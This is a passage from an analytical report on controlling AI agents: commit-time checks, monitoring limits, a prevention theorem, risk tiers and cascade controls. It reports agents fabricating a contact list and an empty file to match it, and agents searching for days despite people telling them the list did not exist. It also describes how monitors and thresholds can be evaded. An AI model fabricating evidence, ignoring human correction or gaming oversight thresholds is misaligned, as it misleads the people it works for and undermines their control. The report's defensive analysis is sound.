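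They tested 16 such operations on a real database and compared several ways of checking at the moment of the action. In the main test, 45.5% of actions were unsafe without a check, while all three checks below prevented every unsafe action.

| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
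| The record the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The action no longer meets its stated conditions | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column includes correct final results that another program produced, and the researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages would differ in a real system. In a second test, with 16 other programs making changes at random times, the record check unnecessarily blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. A crude check would therefore cause the most unnecessary blocking in a busy system with many routine updates.

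Checking conditions is more precise, but someone has to list them all. The researchers added five dangers that their conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and the condition check missed all five. The cruder record check caught three, because those changes had altered the record. At the retailer, a condition check might confirm that the batch is still marked as defective before allowing a refund. It would ignore a corrected typing error in the record, but would not detect a status that had been wrong from the start.

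When the check relied on the agent to report which version of the record it had read, 4.9% of actions were unsafe because some models reported the wrong version. No actions were unsafe when the software tracked the version.

A blocked agent may also try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after a block, in cases where no retry was safe.

| What the agent learned | Agents that tried again |
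|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and the current value | 1.6% |

The database would have blocked the retries as well, so the explanation did not affect safety here. It would matter more in a system like MemTX, where a retry can get past the original check.

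### Conditions that another agent can change

Even a complete list of conditions can fail when two agents act at once. In one of the dangers that Zheng and colleagues added, an agent deletes a file because nothing refers to it, while another program is adding a reference. They first changed the delete command to include a check for references. This worked if the other program had already finished, but in all 100 trials where the two overlapped, the agent deleted a file that was in use. The check ran against the database as it was before the reference became visible.

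Making both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else solved the problem. The agent then had to wait for the other program to finish, and it made no unsafe deletions in 100 trials. The lock added only about 0.2 milliseconds when there was no conflict. A shared lock would also help the retailer's two agents that deleted the original data and the backup. Without one, if both agents checked at the same moment, each would find that the other copy still existed and delete its own. With one, the second agent would see that only one copy was left. The lock works only if every program that can delete either copy uses it.

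A database lock does not prevent changes to information held outside the database. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, describe an agent that orders supplies after checking the stock level, the vendor's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. The certificate's issuer may revoke it while the agent is working, without changing the copy that the agent read. The agent might also record that it has placed the order before the database confirms it, so its record would be wrong if the database then rejected the order.

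Their system records every input the agent used and keeps each one valid until the action commits. A prototype prevented every fault they introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit. The delay is this small only if everyone who can change an input takes part. The retailer could arrange this for its own stock records, but a certificate issuer would have to agree, for each customer's agent, to delay revoking a certificate or at least to confirm it when the action commits.

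### How long an action should wait

All of these checks take milliseconds or seconds, but a person may need hours to discover that a batch is sound. Holding an action for longer gives that person more time. By the earlier formula for a fixed delay, a hold of h hours catches a share 1 − e^(−h/D) of errors, where D is the average detection time. For the busy clerk, with D at four hours, this gives:

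| Length of hold | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 9.2 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught before release | 12% | 63% | 90% | 99.8% |

To catch 90% of errors, a hold must last 2.3 times the average detection time. The hold also delays every correct action. If one defect record in 50 is false, the retailer would delay 49 genuine warnings by more than nine hours for each false one. When the product really is dangerous, customers may use it during the delay and suffer injuries that can't be undone.

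A hold is also useless if nobody looks at the evidence while it lasts. The retailer could instead release the emails as soon as a second person has inspected a sample of the goods. If the inspection took 20 minutes, genuine warnings would go out the same morning. It would also test the one fact that Cordon, MemTX and the database checks all have to accept from the returns agent.

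## Whether detection and repair can be enough against irreversible harm

A second inspection can protect the retailer's customers only if it finishes before the emails go out. Nagaraj and Lee argue more generally that no amount of control that takes effect after an irreversible action is enough, so the only remedy is to put the action out of the agent's reach beforehand. Part of their case is a theorem, so readers can see exactly which assumptions the conclusion needs.

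### The argument for prevention

A bank holds capital as a reserve to absorb losses when borrowers default. This works because the losses are in money, which the reserve can replace. An agent might leak a password, pay the wrong account and break a regulation in a single session, and there is no agreed way to add these harms up in money. Even if there were, a reserve could not make the leaked password secret again.

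The formal argument has four premises:

1. An agent's financial harm is the sum of a recoverable part and an irreversible part.
2. Enough review and reversibility can shrink the recoverable part towards zero.
3. Neither affects the irreversible part. Only prevention does, in proportion to the share of dangerous actions it makes impossible. Each irreversible event costs at least a fixed amount, θ (theta).
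4. The organisation judges the total by its expected shortfall in the worst of a list of attack scenarios, and it has a tolerance that it will not exceed.

If irreversible harm alone exceeds the tolerance, no amount of review or reversibility can bring the total harm below it.

### Expected shortfall and the bound

Expected shortfall at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. With 10,000 sessions, it is the average of the 100 largest losses. Value at risk, a more familiar measure, gives only the loss at the threshold of that group and doesn't reflect how large the losses beyond it are.

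The choice between value at risk and expected shortfall matters here. In a simulation without controls, Nagaraj and Lee found a value at risk of about $17,000 and an expected shortfall of about $166,000. As they added review and reversibility, value at risk fell below their tolerance of $2,500, but expected shortfall never did. The irreversible transfers happened in fewer than 1% of sessions, so value at risk no longer reflected them once the other losses were under control.

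Their Theorem 1.6 gives a minimum for the expected shortfall when there is no preventive control. Let p* be the highest probability of an irreversible event in any scenario, and let τ (tau) be the level, such as 0.99. However much review and reversibility the organisation adds, the expected shortfall is at least:

θ × min{1, p*/(1 − τ)}

The fraction is the share of the worst cases that contain an irreversible event, and "min" stops that share from exceeding 1.

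In the worked example, θ is $50,000, p* is about 0.0059 and τ is 0.99. About 59 sessions in 10,000 contain an irreversible event. Even if review and reversibility removed every other loss, those 59 would remain among the worst 100. Each costs at least $50,000, so the average over the 100 is at least $29,700 (using the unrounded probability), or about 12 times the tolerance. The simulated figure was higher, at $147,979, because a typical irreversible transfer cost well over $50,000. The bound's main practical advantage is that an engineer could calculate it before building anything.

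However, the theorem rules out relying on review and reversibility only if the bound exceeds the tolerance. With these values, that requires p* to be above 0.0005, or one session in 2,000. If irreversible events happened once in a million sessions, the bound would be only $5. The losses in the example are also so large that few businesses would keep running the agent, whatever measure of risk they used. All the irreversible events fall in the worst 1% of sessions, so a shortfall of $147,979 implies an average loss of about $1,480 per session.

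Passing the test is not very reassuring either. At a rate of one event in 2,000 sessions, a company that runs a million sessions a year would stay within its per-session tolerance but have 500 irreversible losses, costing at least $25 million in total.

### Can review stop an irreversible action?

The main conclusion follows almost immediately from A3, because a control assumed to have no effect on a loss cannot reduce it. The theorem adds a way to tell when the remaining loss is too large.

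A3 does not hold in the simulation that Nagaraj and Lee present earlier in the same chapter. Review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, including irreversible transfers, but about 660 irreversible events per million sessions still get through. If review examined every such action, it stopped almost 6,000 of about 6,600.

Nagaraj and Lee point out that review meets a limit of one irreversible event per 1,000 sessions, but they consider this inadequate because the limit would still allow 1,000 such events a year across a million sessions. They conclude that the action has to be impossible, not just rare. This is a reasonable judgement about scale, but it is not a claim that review cannot work.

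They also concede that if review stops a share q of irreversible actions, the bound shrinks to 1 − q times its earlier value and review can partly replace prevention. A3 is then a claim about how a particular system is built, "not a universal law". The table applies this to their example, with two rows using the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

| Irreversible actions that review stops | Minimum shortfall from the bound | Shortfall scaled from the simulation |
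|---|---|---|
| None | $29,700 | $148,000 |
| 13.6% (average tester) | $25,700 | $128,000 |
| 89% (automatic reviewer) | $3,270 | $16,300 |
| 91.6% | $2,500 | $12,400 |
| 98.3% | $500 | $2,500 |

Above 91.6%, the bound no longer shows that review is inadequate. But the simulated losses are larger than the bound assumes, so a reviewer would have to stop about 98% of irreversible actions for review to be adequate. Neither the testers nor the automatic reviewer came close to that rate, although their rates are for dangerous commands, which are only a rough proxy for irreversible payments. The calculation also assumes that review works equally well in every session. An attack that deceives the agent may also deceive an automatic reviewer, which would make q lowest in the sessions where review is most needed.

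A3 is therefore too strong. The practical conclusion holds without it in this example, but would not hold in every case. If the same events were one-sixth as frequent, review that stopped 90% of them would just meet the tolerance, provided the recoverable losses were negligible.

### Is mandatory approval detection or prevention?

The meaning of "only prevention works" depends on what counts as prevention. Nagaraj and Lee class an approval request as review if it appears because a monitor has flagged something suspicious. They class a confirmation step, settlement delay or staged commit as prevention if it applies to every action of a certain kind, because it changes what the agent can do by itself. They also count sending irreversible actions through a separate path with its own authorisation as prevention. Cordon's outbox, which holds every message until the task has passed its checks,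 would presumably count too.

This makes their thesis less strict than it sounds. It rules out relying on a monitor that reacts only after the agent has acted, but it allows a company to let agents propose payments for someone else to release. The thesis is also partly true by definition, since a mandatory check that stops an irreversible action in time counts as prevention.

The label can also make approval look safer than it is, because approval combines a rule with a decision. If the payment service rejects any payment without a manager's approval, the rule is preventive because the agent cannot pay on its own. But the decision relies on detection, because the manager has to notice when a payment is wrong. A company with mandatory approval should therefore use its approvers' actual catch rate as q in the formula, not 100%. By contrast, a payment service that refuses any refund above €500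 does not depend on anyone noticing an error.

### What a monitor can do while an agent runs

Nagaraj and Lee's second argument is about monitoring an agent as it works. In their model, an agent that starts to misbehave drifts towards a limit, and monitors take noisy readings of the agent at intervals. If the harm is reversible, monitoring works as long as detection and reaction together take less time than the drift.

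One example is a trading agent whose borrowing would take 20 seconds to reach its limit. The monitor needs about 35 readings to detect a problem with confidence. If it takes a reading every tenth of a second, it detects the problem in about 3.5 seconds and reacts in another 0.05 seconds, well within the 20 seconds. If it takes a reading every 30 seconds, detection takes about 17 minutes.

Adding monitors helps only if the new ones measure something the existing ones don't. Suppose several monitors count a coding agent's destructive operations, but none records what those operations affect. If the agent moves from a scratch copy to the main version of the code and continues destructive operations at the same rate, none of the monitors will detect the change.

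For irreversible harm the result is much bleaker. The model treats an irreversible act as an instantaneous event that occurs at a constant rate Λ (lambda). The probability of at least one in a period T is:

1 − e^(−ΛT)

In the illustrative settings for a coding agent, such an event happens once a day on average, so the probability of at least one in eight hours is 28%. Changing the number of monitors, how often they check or how forcefully they can intervene doesn't change this probability. Removing enough of the agent's permissions to halve the rate would reduce it to 15%.

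All of this assumes "commit exogeneity", Nagaraj and Lee's term for the idea that the rate of irreversible events depends only on what the agent is able to do, not on the monitors. They defend this by arguing that a halt helps only if it comes before the commit, and an instantaneous act leaves no time for one. Their simulation agrees with the formula, but it had to, because it generates the irreversible events independently of the monitors.

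The assumption leaves out warning signs. An instantaneous act can follow minutes of visible trouble. At PocketOS, a monitor that stopped the agent when it picked up the stray access token would have prevented the deletion, even though the deletion took only seconds.

The model includes a "violating" state in which irreversible acts can be more frequent, but its monitors cannot end that state. If they could, for example by shutting the agent down, the earlier race between detection and commitment would apply. Suppose a misbehaving agent takes an average of ten minutes to do something irreversible, and a monitor stops it after an average of two. Harm would then come first in 2/(10 + 2), or about 17%, of cases. Monitoring would prevent harm in the other 83%, but it would not prevent irreversible acts that come without warning.

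Nagaraj and Lee accept that harm becomes partly controllable when there is a delay between starting an action and making it final. For the trading agent above, a ten-second hold on each order would give the faster monitor enough time in most cases. They classify the hold as prevention, but its value comes from the monitoring it makes possible.

Better detection may also push attackers towards irreversible harm. In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker with a fixed amount of effort. As detection of reversible attacks improves, the attacker shifts effort to irreversible ones, which detection can't undo. This does not apply to honest mistakes like the returns agent's.

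### Risk across many actions

Shu and Wei reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI system will always be correct, so safety should depend on limiting what it can do alone. They propose three boundaries:

- AI systems have no authority over decisions with a large expected cost of reversal.
- They have no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons, energy controls, capital accounts or privileged credentials.
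- They cannot expand their own permissions or capacity faster than a rate that outsiders set and review.

A theorem is meant to show that people keep the most control if all three boundaries hold. Control here combines how many decisions a system makes, how much they matter, how widely they spread and how many take effect without anyone outside being able to reverse them. The proof is weak because it limits the AI system's control without establishing that the limit is below the level of human control, so it is better to treat the boundaries as a design proposal.

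The case for them also relies on the earlier formula for the chance of at least one harmful action. With a separate probability pⱼ of an irreversible loss for each action, it becomes:

1 − ∏(1 − pⱼ)

For 1,000 actions that each have a 0.1% chance of causing a loss, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one loss. It requires the actions to be independent once the state of the system is known. Suppose a faulty data feed makes one day in ten dangerous. Each action has a 1% chance of causing a loss on those days and no chance on other days. The average chance per action is still 0.1%.

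| 1,000 actions a day | Same risk every day | All the risk on one day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one loss on a given day | 63% | 10% |
| Average losses on a day that has any | 1.6 | 10 |

Using the average probability and treating all actions as independent overstates the chance that anything goes wrong and understates how bad it is when something does. Nagaraj and Lee found a milder version of this in a simulation where the rate of harmful actions fluctuated. The chance of at least one harmful action was 41.2%, compared with 42.3% at a steady rate, but the worst outcomes were worse.

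If nothing is known about how the actions are related, the chance of a loss could be anywhere from the largest single probability to the sum of all the probabilities. For the 1,000 actions, that range is 0.1% to 100%. The formula is useful only to someone who knows what the actions have in common, such as a shared model, credential or data source.

The formula also shows why controls can be selective, since an action that cannot cause an irreversible loss adds nothing to the total risk. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls appear irreversible, or about 80 in 10,000. If each of those 80 had an independent 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss would be 7.7%. If all 10,000 calls carried the same risk, a loss would be almost certain. The 7.7% figure is optimistic for connected agents because it leaves out reversible calls that set off irreversible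 ones.

### What prevention costs

An agent that loses a permission can no longer do the useful work that depended on it. Nagaraj and Lee partly account for this by giving prevention the highest cost of any control, at 4.0 per unit compared with 1.0 for review and 1.2 for reversibility. The lowest-cost acceptable combination in their example removes 99% of the irreversible actions, and prevention accounts for 3.96 of its total cost of 8.88. But the calculation has no separate term for lost benefits, so it cannot be used to judge when an agent's work is worth the risk.

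A simple test for whether to remove a permission compares the benefit of each use, b, with the probability of an irreversible loss, p, multiplied by its size, L. On average, removing the permission is worthwhile when pL is greater than b. Suppose one large refund in 10,000 goes badly wrong and costs the retailer €50,000, an average of €5 per refund. The retailer should remove the permission if automation saves €2 of staff time per refund, but keep it if automation saves €10, unless the retailer could not survive a €50,000 loss.

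An option between the two is often better. If the payment service rejected refunds above €500, the same error would cost at most €0.05 per refund on average, and the agent could still handle all the smaller ones. Other permissions can be removed without limiting the agent's work because it doesn't need them. PocketOS needed its token only to manage web addresses, so the token didn't need permission to delete a storage volume.

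Forbidding an action can also cause irreversible harm. Shu and Wei include the shutdown of critical infrastructure among the decisions that AI systems should never make alone. That rule makes sense as a guard against mistaken shutdowns, but if equipment is about to fail, waiting for a person could do more harm than letting the system act. Neither paper's model includes the harm from acting too late.

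### The case for resilience

A broader objection is that the effort might do more good elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" against AI risks and argue that resilience, which they call the most neglected part, must become central. They are writing about society's response to AI in general, not about agents' permissions. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) set out a resilience agenda for critical infrastructure in the United States, where they think AI adoption is growing faster than the ability to manage its risks.

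For agents, the best argument for resilience is that prevention usually requires someone to identify the dangerous action in advance. The command that emptied the personal website's database in July 2026, for example, looked harmless. A backup the agent can't reach protects against that command as well as a stolen password or a careless employee. At PocketOS, the off-site copy saved the data after the limits on permissions failed.

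Nagaraj and Lee could accept most of this. They agree that detection and reversibility work well against recoverable harm, and a backup that no agent can delete makes the loss of a database recoverable. Such a backup also fits their idea of prevention, because it makes it impossible for an agent to destroy the last copy. The two sides differ more over harms that have no equivalent of a backup. Insurance could compensate the retailer for a data leak, but it would not make a customer's home address private again.

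Shu and Wei challenge the idea of weighing each permission separately. They expect organisations to relax limits in small steps, starting with automated recommendations and moving to low-risk actions, then wider access to tools, then exceptions and automatic retries. Each step brings an immediate saving, while the added risk is spread thinly and hard to see. A company could approve every step on its merits and end up with an arrangement it would have rejected at the start. They also warn that a person who approves proposals under time pressure, without a real alternative, has only ceremonial control. Their argument is a good reason to set a few fixed limits in advance for losses an organisation could not bear, but it doesn't justify banning every action that cannot be undone.

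Measuring how often irreversible losses occur could settle some of these disagreements, because the answer depends heavily on that rate. In the $50,000 example, the bound requires prevention only if the loss occurs more than once in 2,000 sessions. A busy company could feasibly observe about 6,000 independent sessions, and if none had such a loss, it could be 95% confident that the rate is below that threshold. This evidence would be much less useful against attackers, who can change their methods as soon as the old ones stop working.

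## Why controls are made stricter for higher tiers of agents

Few companies can observe 6,000 sessions of every agent before deciding how to control it. Most governance schemes instead sort agents into tiers, based on features that can be checked in advance, and apply stricter controls to the higher tiers. The schemes use different features, so the same agent can rank low in one and high in another.

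### What the schemes rank

The simplest schemes rank agents by autonomy. Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed five levels named after the user's role, and Safin and Balta adapt them. From level 1 to level 5, an Operator directs every action, a Collaborator shares the work, a Consultant confirms the direction of the agent's plan, an Approver signs off on consequential steps, and an Observer monitors and steps in only if necessary. The agent's tools don't affect its level, so an agent that summarises news and one that pays invoices can both be at level 5.

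In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues also consider what happens when the agent cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | What happens if it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but takes no action | A person is already doing the task |
| T1 | Takes single actions on request | The person carries on |
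| T2 | Completes a multi-step task while a person approves each material action | The person carries on |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a defined hazard arises | A person takes over after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts without approval, inside limits that software enforces | The system moves to a tested safe state |

Hsu and colleagues give an agent the status U, for "unprofiled", if nobody has specified its limits or fallback, and they treat this as a problem to fix. They also classify agents by evidence as well as settings, so a T2 agent counts as T3 if the logs show that people approve everything by reflex. To measure this, they suggest planting incorrect proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. Many agents labelled T2 might fail this test, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

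Other scales rank agents by what they can do. Safin and Balta's agency levels run from reasoning about supplied text to making changes that are hard to undo. Hsu and colleagues list twelve classes of action, from A1 (reading data) to A12 (creating other agents or giving them credentials). Considering actions alone, they rate an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval as riskier than a fully autonomous agent that only reads data.

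In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve features, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people an error could affect. A single 3, or level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, which they say helps to separate low from medium risk. But under their published rules, a single 2 makes an agent at least Tier 2, so the average never changes the result.

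Nagaraj and Lee sort agents by autonomy, reversibility and reach, but give no cut-off scores. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues instead rank settings by how much common governance binds the agents that interact. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow shared rules. In open environments, agents interact without any common authority.

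### Where the rankings disagree

Suppose nobody approves the actions of the fictional retailer's four agents, and the retailer has a standing contract with its supplier. The placements below are judgements, because several definitions are open to interpretation.

| Scheme | Returns agent | Refund agent | Purchasing agent | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: autonomy | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 5 |
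| Hsu and colleagues: autonomy | U | U | U | U |
| Hsu and colleagues: action | A5, reversible | A9, irreversible | A8, partially reversible | A7, hard to reverse |
| Safin and Balta: agency | Level 4 or 5 | Level 5 | Level 4, then 5 | Level 5 |
| Liu and colleagues: combined risk | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| Nagaraj and Lee: combined risk | Low or high | High | High | High |
| Reid and colleagues: governance | Singular | Singular | Federated | Open, if customers' agents read the emails |

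The returns agent is the hardest to assign to a tier. Safin and Balta put editable fields at level 4 and updates to authoritative records at level 5, and the batch status fits both levels. On Nagaraj and Lee's criteria, the agent is low-risk if its reach is only one database field, but high-risk if that reach includes everything other agents do because of the field.

The action classes are also a misleading guide to urgency. The email agent is in a lower class than the refund agent, but in the earlier timeline the clerk would need to stop the emails first.

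Adding an approval step affects some rankings but not others. If a manager had to approve each refund, the refund agent would drop to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It could become T2 once the retailer had set its limits and shown that the approvals were genuine. It would remain in ARC's Tier 3 however good the approval process was, because its power to execute transactions and the irreversibility of its payments each score 3.

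ARC's rule may also put too many agents in the top tier. If each of the twelve features had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, about 72% of agents would be in Tier 3. A company would then need another way to decide which of those agents to deal with first.

### The argument for scaling controls

The case for stricter controls at higher tiers has four premises:

1. Nobody can correct irreversible harm afterwards, so a control has to act before the harm occurs.
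2. Integration, in which other systems act on an agent's output, enlarges the harm.
3. Autonomy removes chances to intercept an error.
4. Controls take money, time and useful work, so the strictest ones should go where they prevent the most harm.

The conclusion is that controls should become stricter as irreversibility, integration and autonomy rise together.

The premise about irreversible harm, which Nagaraj and Lee's prevention theorem builds on, is true almost by definition. But it concerns when a control must act, not how strict it should be. The retailer may send thousands of delivery notices a day, all irreversible and nearly all harmless. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* handles this better by considering an action's stakes separately from its reversibility. It also considers the agent's "affordances", such as long-term memory or the freedom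 to choose and combine tools.

Integration doesn't always increase harm. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, teams of agents that checked one another's work made fewer factual errors than single agents. Harm grows when a link passes on an output without an independent check, so the number of connections is a poor measure of potential harm. For example, linking the returns agent to a laboratory that retests samples could make the retailer safer.

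More autonomy gives people fewer chances to catch errors, but how much this matters depends on how many errors they would have caught. In the earlier example of 12 steps, removing an average human tester would barely change the chance of harm, while removing the automatic reviewer would greatly increase it. Hsu and colleagues add that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. For example, a T4 refund agent has more autonomy than a T3 one, but it can do less damage if its payment service rejects every refund above €500 while the T3 agent asks a tired clerk about each one.

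The case for reserving the strictest controls for higher tiers is strongest where human attention is scarce. Suppose the retailer's agents take 1,000 actions a day, eight of them irreversible, and a reviewer can examine 50. Choosing 50 at random would include 5% of the irreversible actions on average, but choosing by reversibility would include all eight. Sending people fewer requests may also help them concentrate, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command less often after many requests.

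Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy should have less agency, because people have fewer opportunities to correct it. Even under strict rules, they accept an agent that monitors new legislation without supervision, since it cannot change official records. They also accept a powerful agent that acts only when a person triggers each step. An agent that files contracts by itself from start to finish is the hardest to justify. They illustrate this tradeoff with a sketch and do not assume a particular formula.

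The way a scheme combines its scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent scores 3 for autonomy, 1 for irreversibility and 1 for integration, while another scores 2 for each. Taking the highest score, as ARC does, ranks the first agent as riskier. Multiplying the scores ranks the second as riskier, by 8 to 3. Multiplication fits better, because an autonomous agent with no serious effects can do little harm. But a score of 3 does not mean three times as much risk as a score of 1, so the products are only a rough guide. If a company has estimates of probabilities and losses, it should use those instead.

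### How a low-tier agent can cause high-tier harm

Tiers usually describe single agents, but a low-tier agent can start a cascade through a high-tier one. If the retailer rated the returns agent only by its own action, an editable database entry, it would apply light controls there and reserve strict ones, such as a spending limit, a secure login and a complete log, for the refund agent. These strict controls confirm that the refund agent may pay a given amount to a given customer, but they cannot detect an error about whether the goods are defective, because the refund agent has no evidence about that.

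Safin and Balta's legislation monitor has the same weakness. It posts briefings to an internal dashboard, which seems safe if only people read them. But if another agent uses the dashboard to update the company's procedures, a mistaken briefing can change how the whole company works. The monitor's autonomy and tools would stay the same, so its position on both scales would not change.

Reid and colleagues describe a case that shows how little power an agent needs to start a cascading failure. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was the list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed.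 They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each agent lost more than eight hours.

The agents lost only time, but this is a real case of one agent's error leading others into further errors. The first two steps were a false statement and an empty file, which most action scales would rate as minor. Using models from different companies did not stop the errors from spreading.

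Rating agents one at a time can also miss a fault they share. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a platform where employees build their own agents. A compromised tool in the platform's catalogue could affect every agent at once without appearing in any individual assessment.

These examples show that an agent's tier cannot be worked out from that agent alone. The argument for stricter controls at higher tiers still holds, as long as the rating includes what other systems do with the agent's output.

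### Rating systems and paths

The simplest fix is to rate the system as a whole. Under ARC, a multi-agent system gets the highest tier of any agent in it, so the returns agent would be under the same strict controls as the refund agent.

This rule can put many systems in the top tier even when few agents belong there. If 5% of agents were in Tier 3 and companies grouped agents at random, 40% of ten-agent systems and 92% of 50-agent systems would contain at least one Tier 3 agent. Someone also has to decide where a system ends, which is difficult when a shared database connects most of a company.

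The rule can also rate a system too low. The retailer's two agents deleted the original data and its backup, and either deletion alone would have been reversible. Both agents could therefore score low for reversibility, and the pair would inherit that low score. For such combinations, Hsu and colleagues record the class of the combined action as well as each agent's own. In their example, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

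A more precise method is to rate each action by what it can set off. Let c(a) be an action's own class, and let d₁ to dₙ be the later actions that it can trigger without an independent check. Its effective class is then:

E(a) = max{c(a), c(d₁), …, c(dₙ)}

On Hsu and colleagues' scale, changing a batch's status to "defective" is A5, but it can trigger an email (A7), an order (A8) and refunds (A9), so its effective class is A9. Editing a note that no other system reads stays at A5. The same agent therefore needs strict controls for changing the status and light ones for editing the note.

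Unlike ARC's rule, this method lowers an action's rating when there is a good check on it. If someone independently inspected the goods before any of the three agents could act, the status change would drop back to A5. An inspection that delayed only the emails would leave the status change at A9, because the refunds would still go ahead.

The method needs a map of the links, and parts of the map will be missing or out of date. An employee might connect a new automation to the status field without telling whoever rated the returns agent. Hsu and colleagues propose that the company record how its agents communicate and who can delegate what, and that it normally cancel an agent's assessment when a new delegation path appears. These measures help with formal links, but not with a misleading summary that influences another agent a month later.

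A fixed limit helps when nobody knows all the paths by which an error could spread. Hsu and colleagues propose that a platform for building agents enforce a maximum level of autonomy and a closed set of actions in every session. One session that exceeded these limits would disprove the platform's safety claim and invalidate the assessment of every agent that relied on it. The retailer could set its own limit by having the payment service cap the total refunds triggered by any one batch record at €2,000. This would limit the loss from a false record even if the retailer had never mapped the path to the payment service. It would also delay refunds when a large batch was in fact defective.

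Reid and colleagues recommend testing the connected system as a whole. Engineers can corrupt a message, delay a reply or disable an agent, and check whether the other agents contain the fault. Such tests require many runs because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results. A company could begin with the paths that have the highest effective class.

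### Which control interrupts which mechanism

ARC's examples for Tier 1 are documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Its examples for Tier 2 are limits on the model's behaviour, an emergency stop and closer monitoring, and those for Tier 3 include validation by an outside party. Many of these controls help people notice or investigate a failure but do not stop one.

Hsu and colleagues' list of 55 controls is closer to what connected agents need, because it includes spending caps, limits on delegation and limits on how far a failure can spread. The table below applies the idea of an effective class to seven common controls. Each control also applies to effects more serious than the one listed in its row.

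| Control | Use it once an unchecked path leads to | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Any side effect | The harmful action itself, whatever the agent's reason for it |
| Tested shutdown | Any repeated side effect | Further actions by the agent and by any agents it has created |
| Rate limits | Effects that need compensation | Growth in the number of people affected before somebody notices |
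| Staged release | Effects that need compensation | The commit, which leaves time to withdraw the action |
| Segmentation | Effects in several departments | Spread from one group of systems to another |
| Second approval | Irreversible effects | A mistake that one person or agent would otherwise turn into action |
| Circuit breakers | Irreversible effects from several agents | A burst or loop that stays within each agent's own limit |

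Narrow permissions belong at every level because withholding access an agent doesn't need has little downside. Reid and colleagues would also narrow authority each time one agent delegates to another, and check it again before every privileged action. Without that check, an agent could keep using a permission after someone had withdrawn it.

A rate limit slows all of an agent's actions, whether or not they are errors, which gives people more time to notice a mistake. If the refund agent could pay at most 50 customers an hour, a clerk who noticed the false record after four hours would limit the loss to 200 refunds, or €4,000 instead of €10,000. The limit would also make 500 customers with a genuinely defective product wait up to ten hours for their refunds.

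A circuit breaker stops activity when a total crosses a threshold. For example, the retailer could pause all its agents when one record leads to more than 100 external actions. A real defect would produce the same pattern as a false record, so the breaker could only prompt someone to investigate. Reid and colleagues note that good thresholds are hard to choose. In a shared market, they suggest keeping the thresholds secret so that agents cannot stay just below them.

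A second approval is useful only if the approver has independent evidence and enough time. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and tracking how long decisions take, how often reviewers overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. When the workload exceeds the cap, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, but the effective class should determine which actions qualify, because the false batch record would pass as a routine edit if judged by its own class.

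A shutdown can cause harm if nobody has tested what it leaves running or unfinished. Stopping an agent may not stop the agents it created, so Reid and colleagues recommend that the stop signal pass down to them and that each have a fixed lifespan in case the signal doesn't reach it. A shutdown could also halt the retailer's email agent after it has sent a false notice but before it has sent the correction. A proper test would include a shutdown at that point.

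All these controls add cost, and Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. It recommends layering checks for failures before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches every failure.

### When agents belong to different organisations

Reid and colleagues' tiers show how much control anyone has over an agent, and that control falls as the risks grow. Most tier schemes instead rank agents by how much control they need.

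| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | The organisation knows its own agents | Shared rules bind the participants | Independent verification, or none |
| Who can stop a cascade | The organisation | Each participant in its own systems, and the operator in the shared ones | No single party |
| Who can undo its effects | The organisation, where they are reversible | Participants, with one another's cooperation | Often nobody |
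| Who can see the whole chain | The organisation, if its logs connect | Participants, if they combine their records | Nobody |

The retailer alone governs its four agents, but it does not govern the supplier's agent, so it cannot reverse that agent's actions or read its logs. Reid and colleagues call these problems "cross-boundary irreversibility" and "cross-organisational opacity". An order the retailer could have withdrawn internally becomes hard to reverse once another company has acted on it, and any dispute then takes as long as people or courts need to resolve it.

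A contract can restore some of the lost control, for example by requiring a one-hour clearance period before either side acts on an order. In the earlier timeline, the supplier's agent could then not book the lorry until after 11:00, instead of at 10:20, so the clerk would have another 40 minutes to cancel. The contract could also define terms such as "authorised" and "delivery", since two agents can interpret the same correctly formatted message differently.

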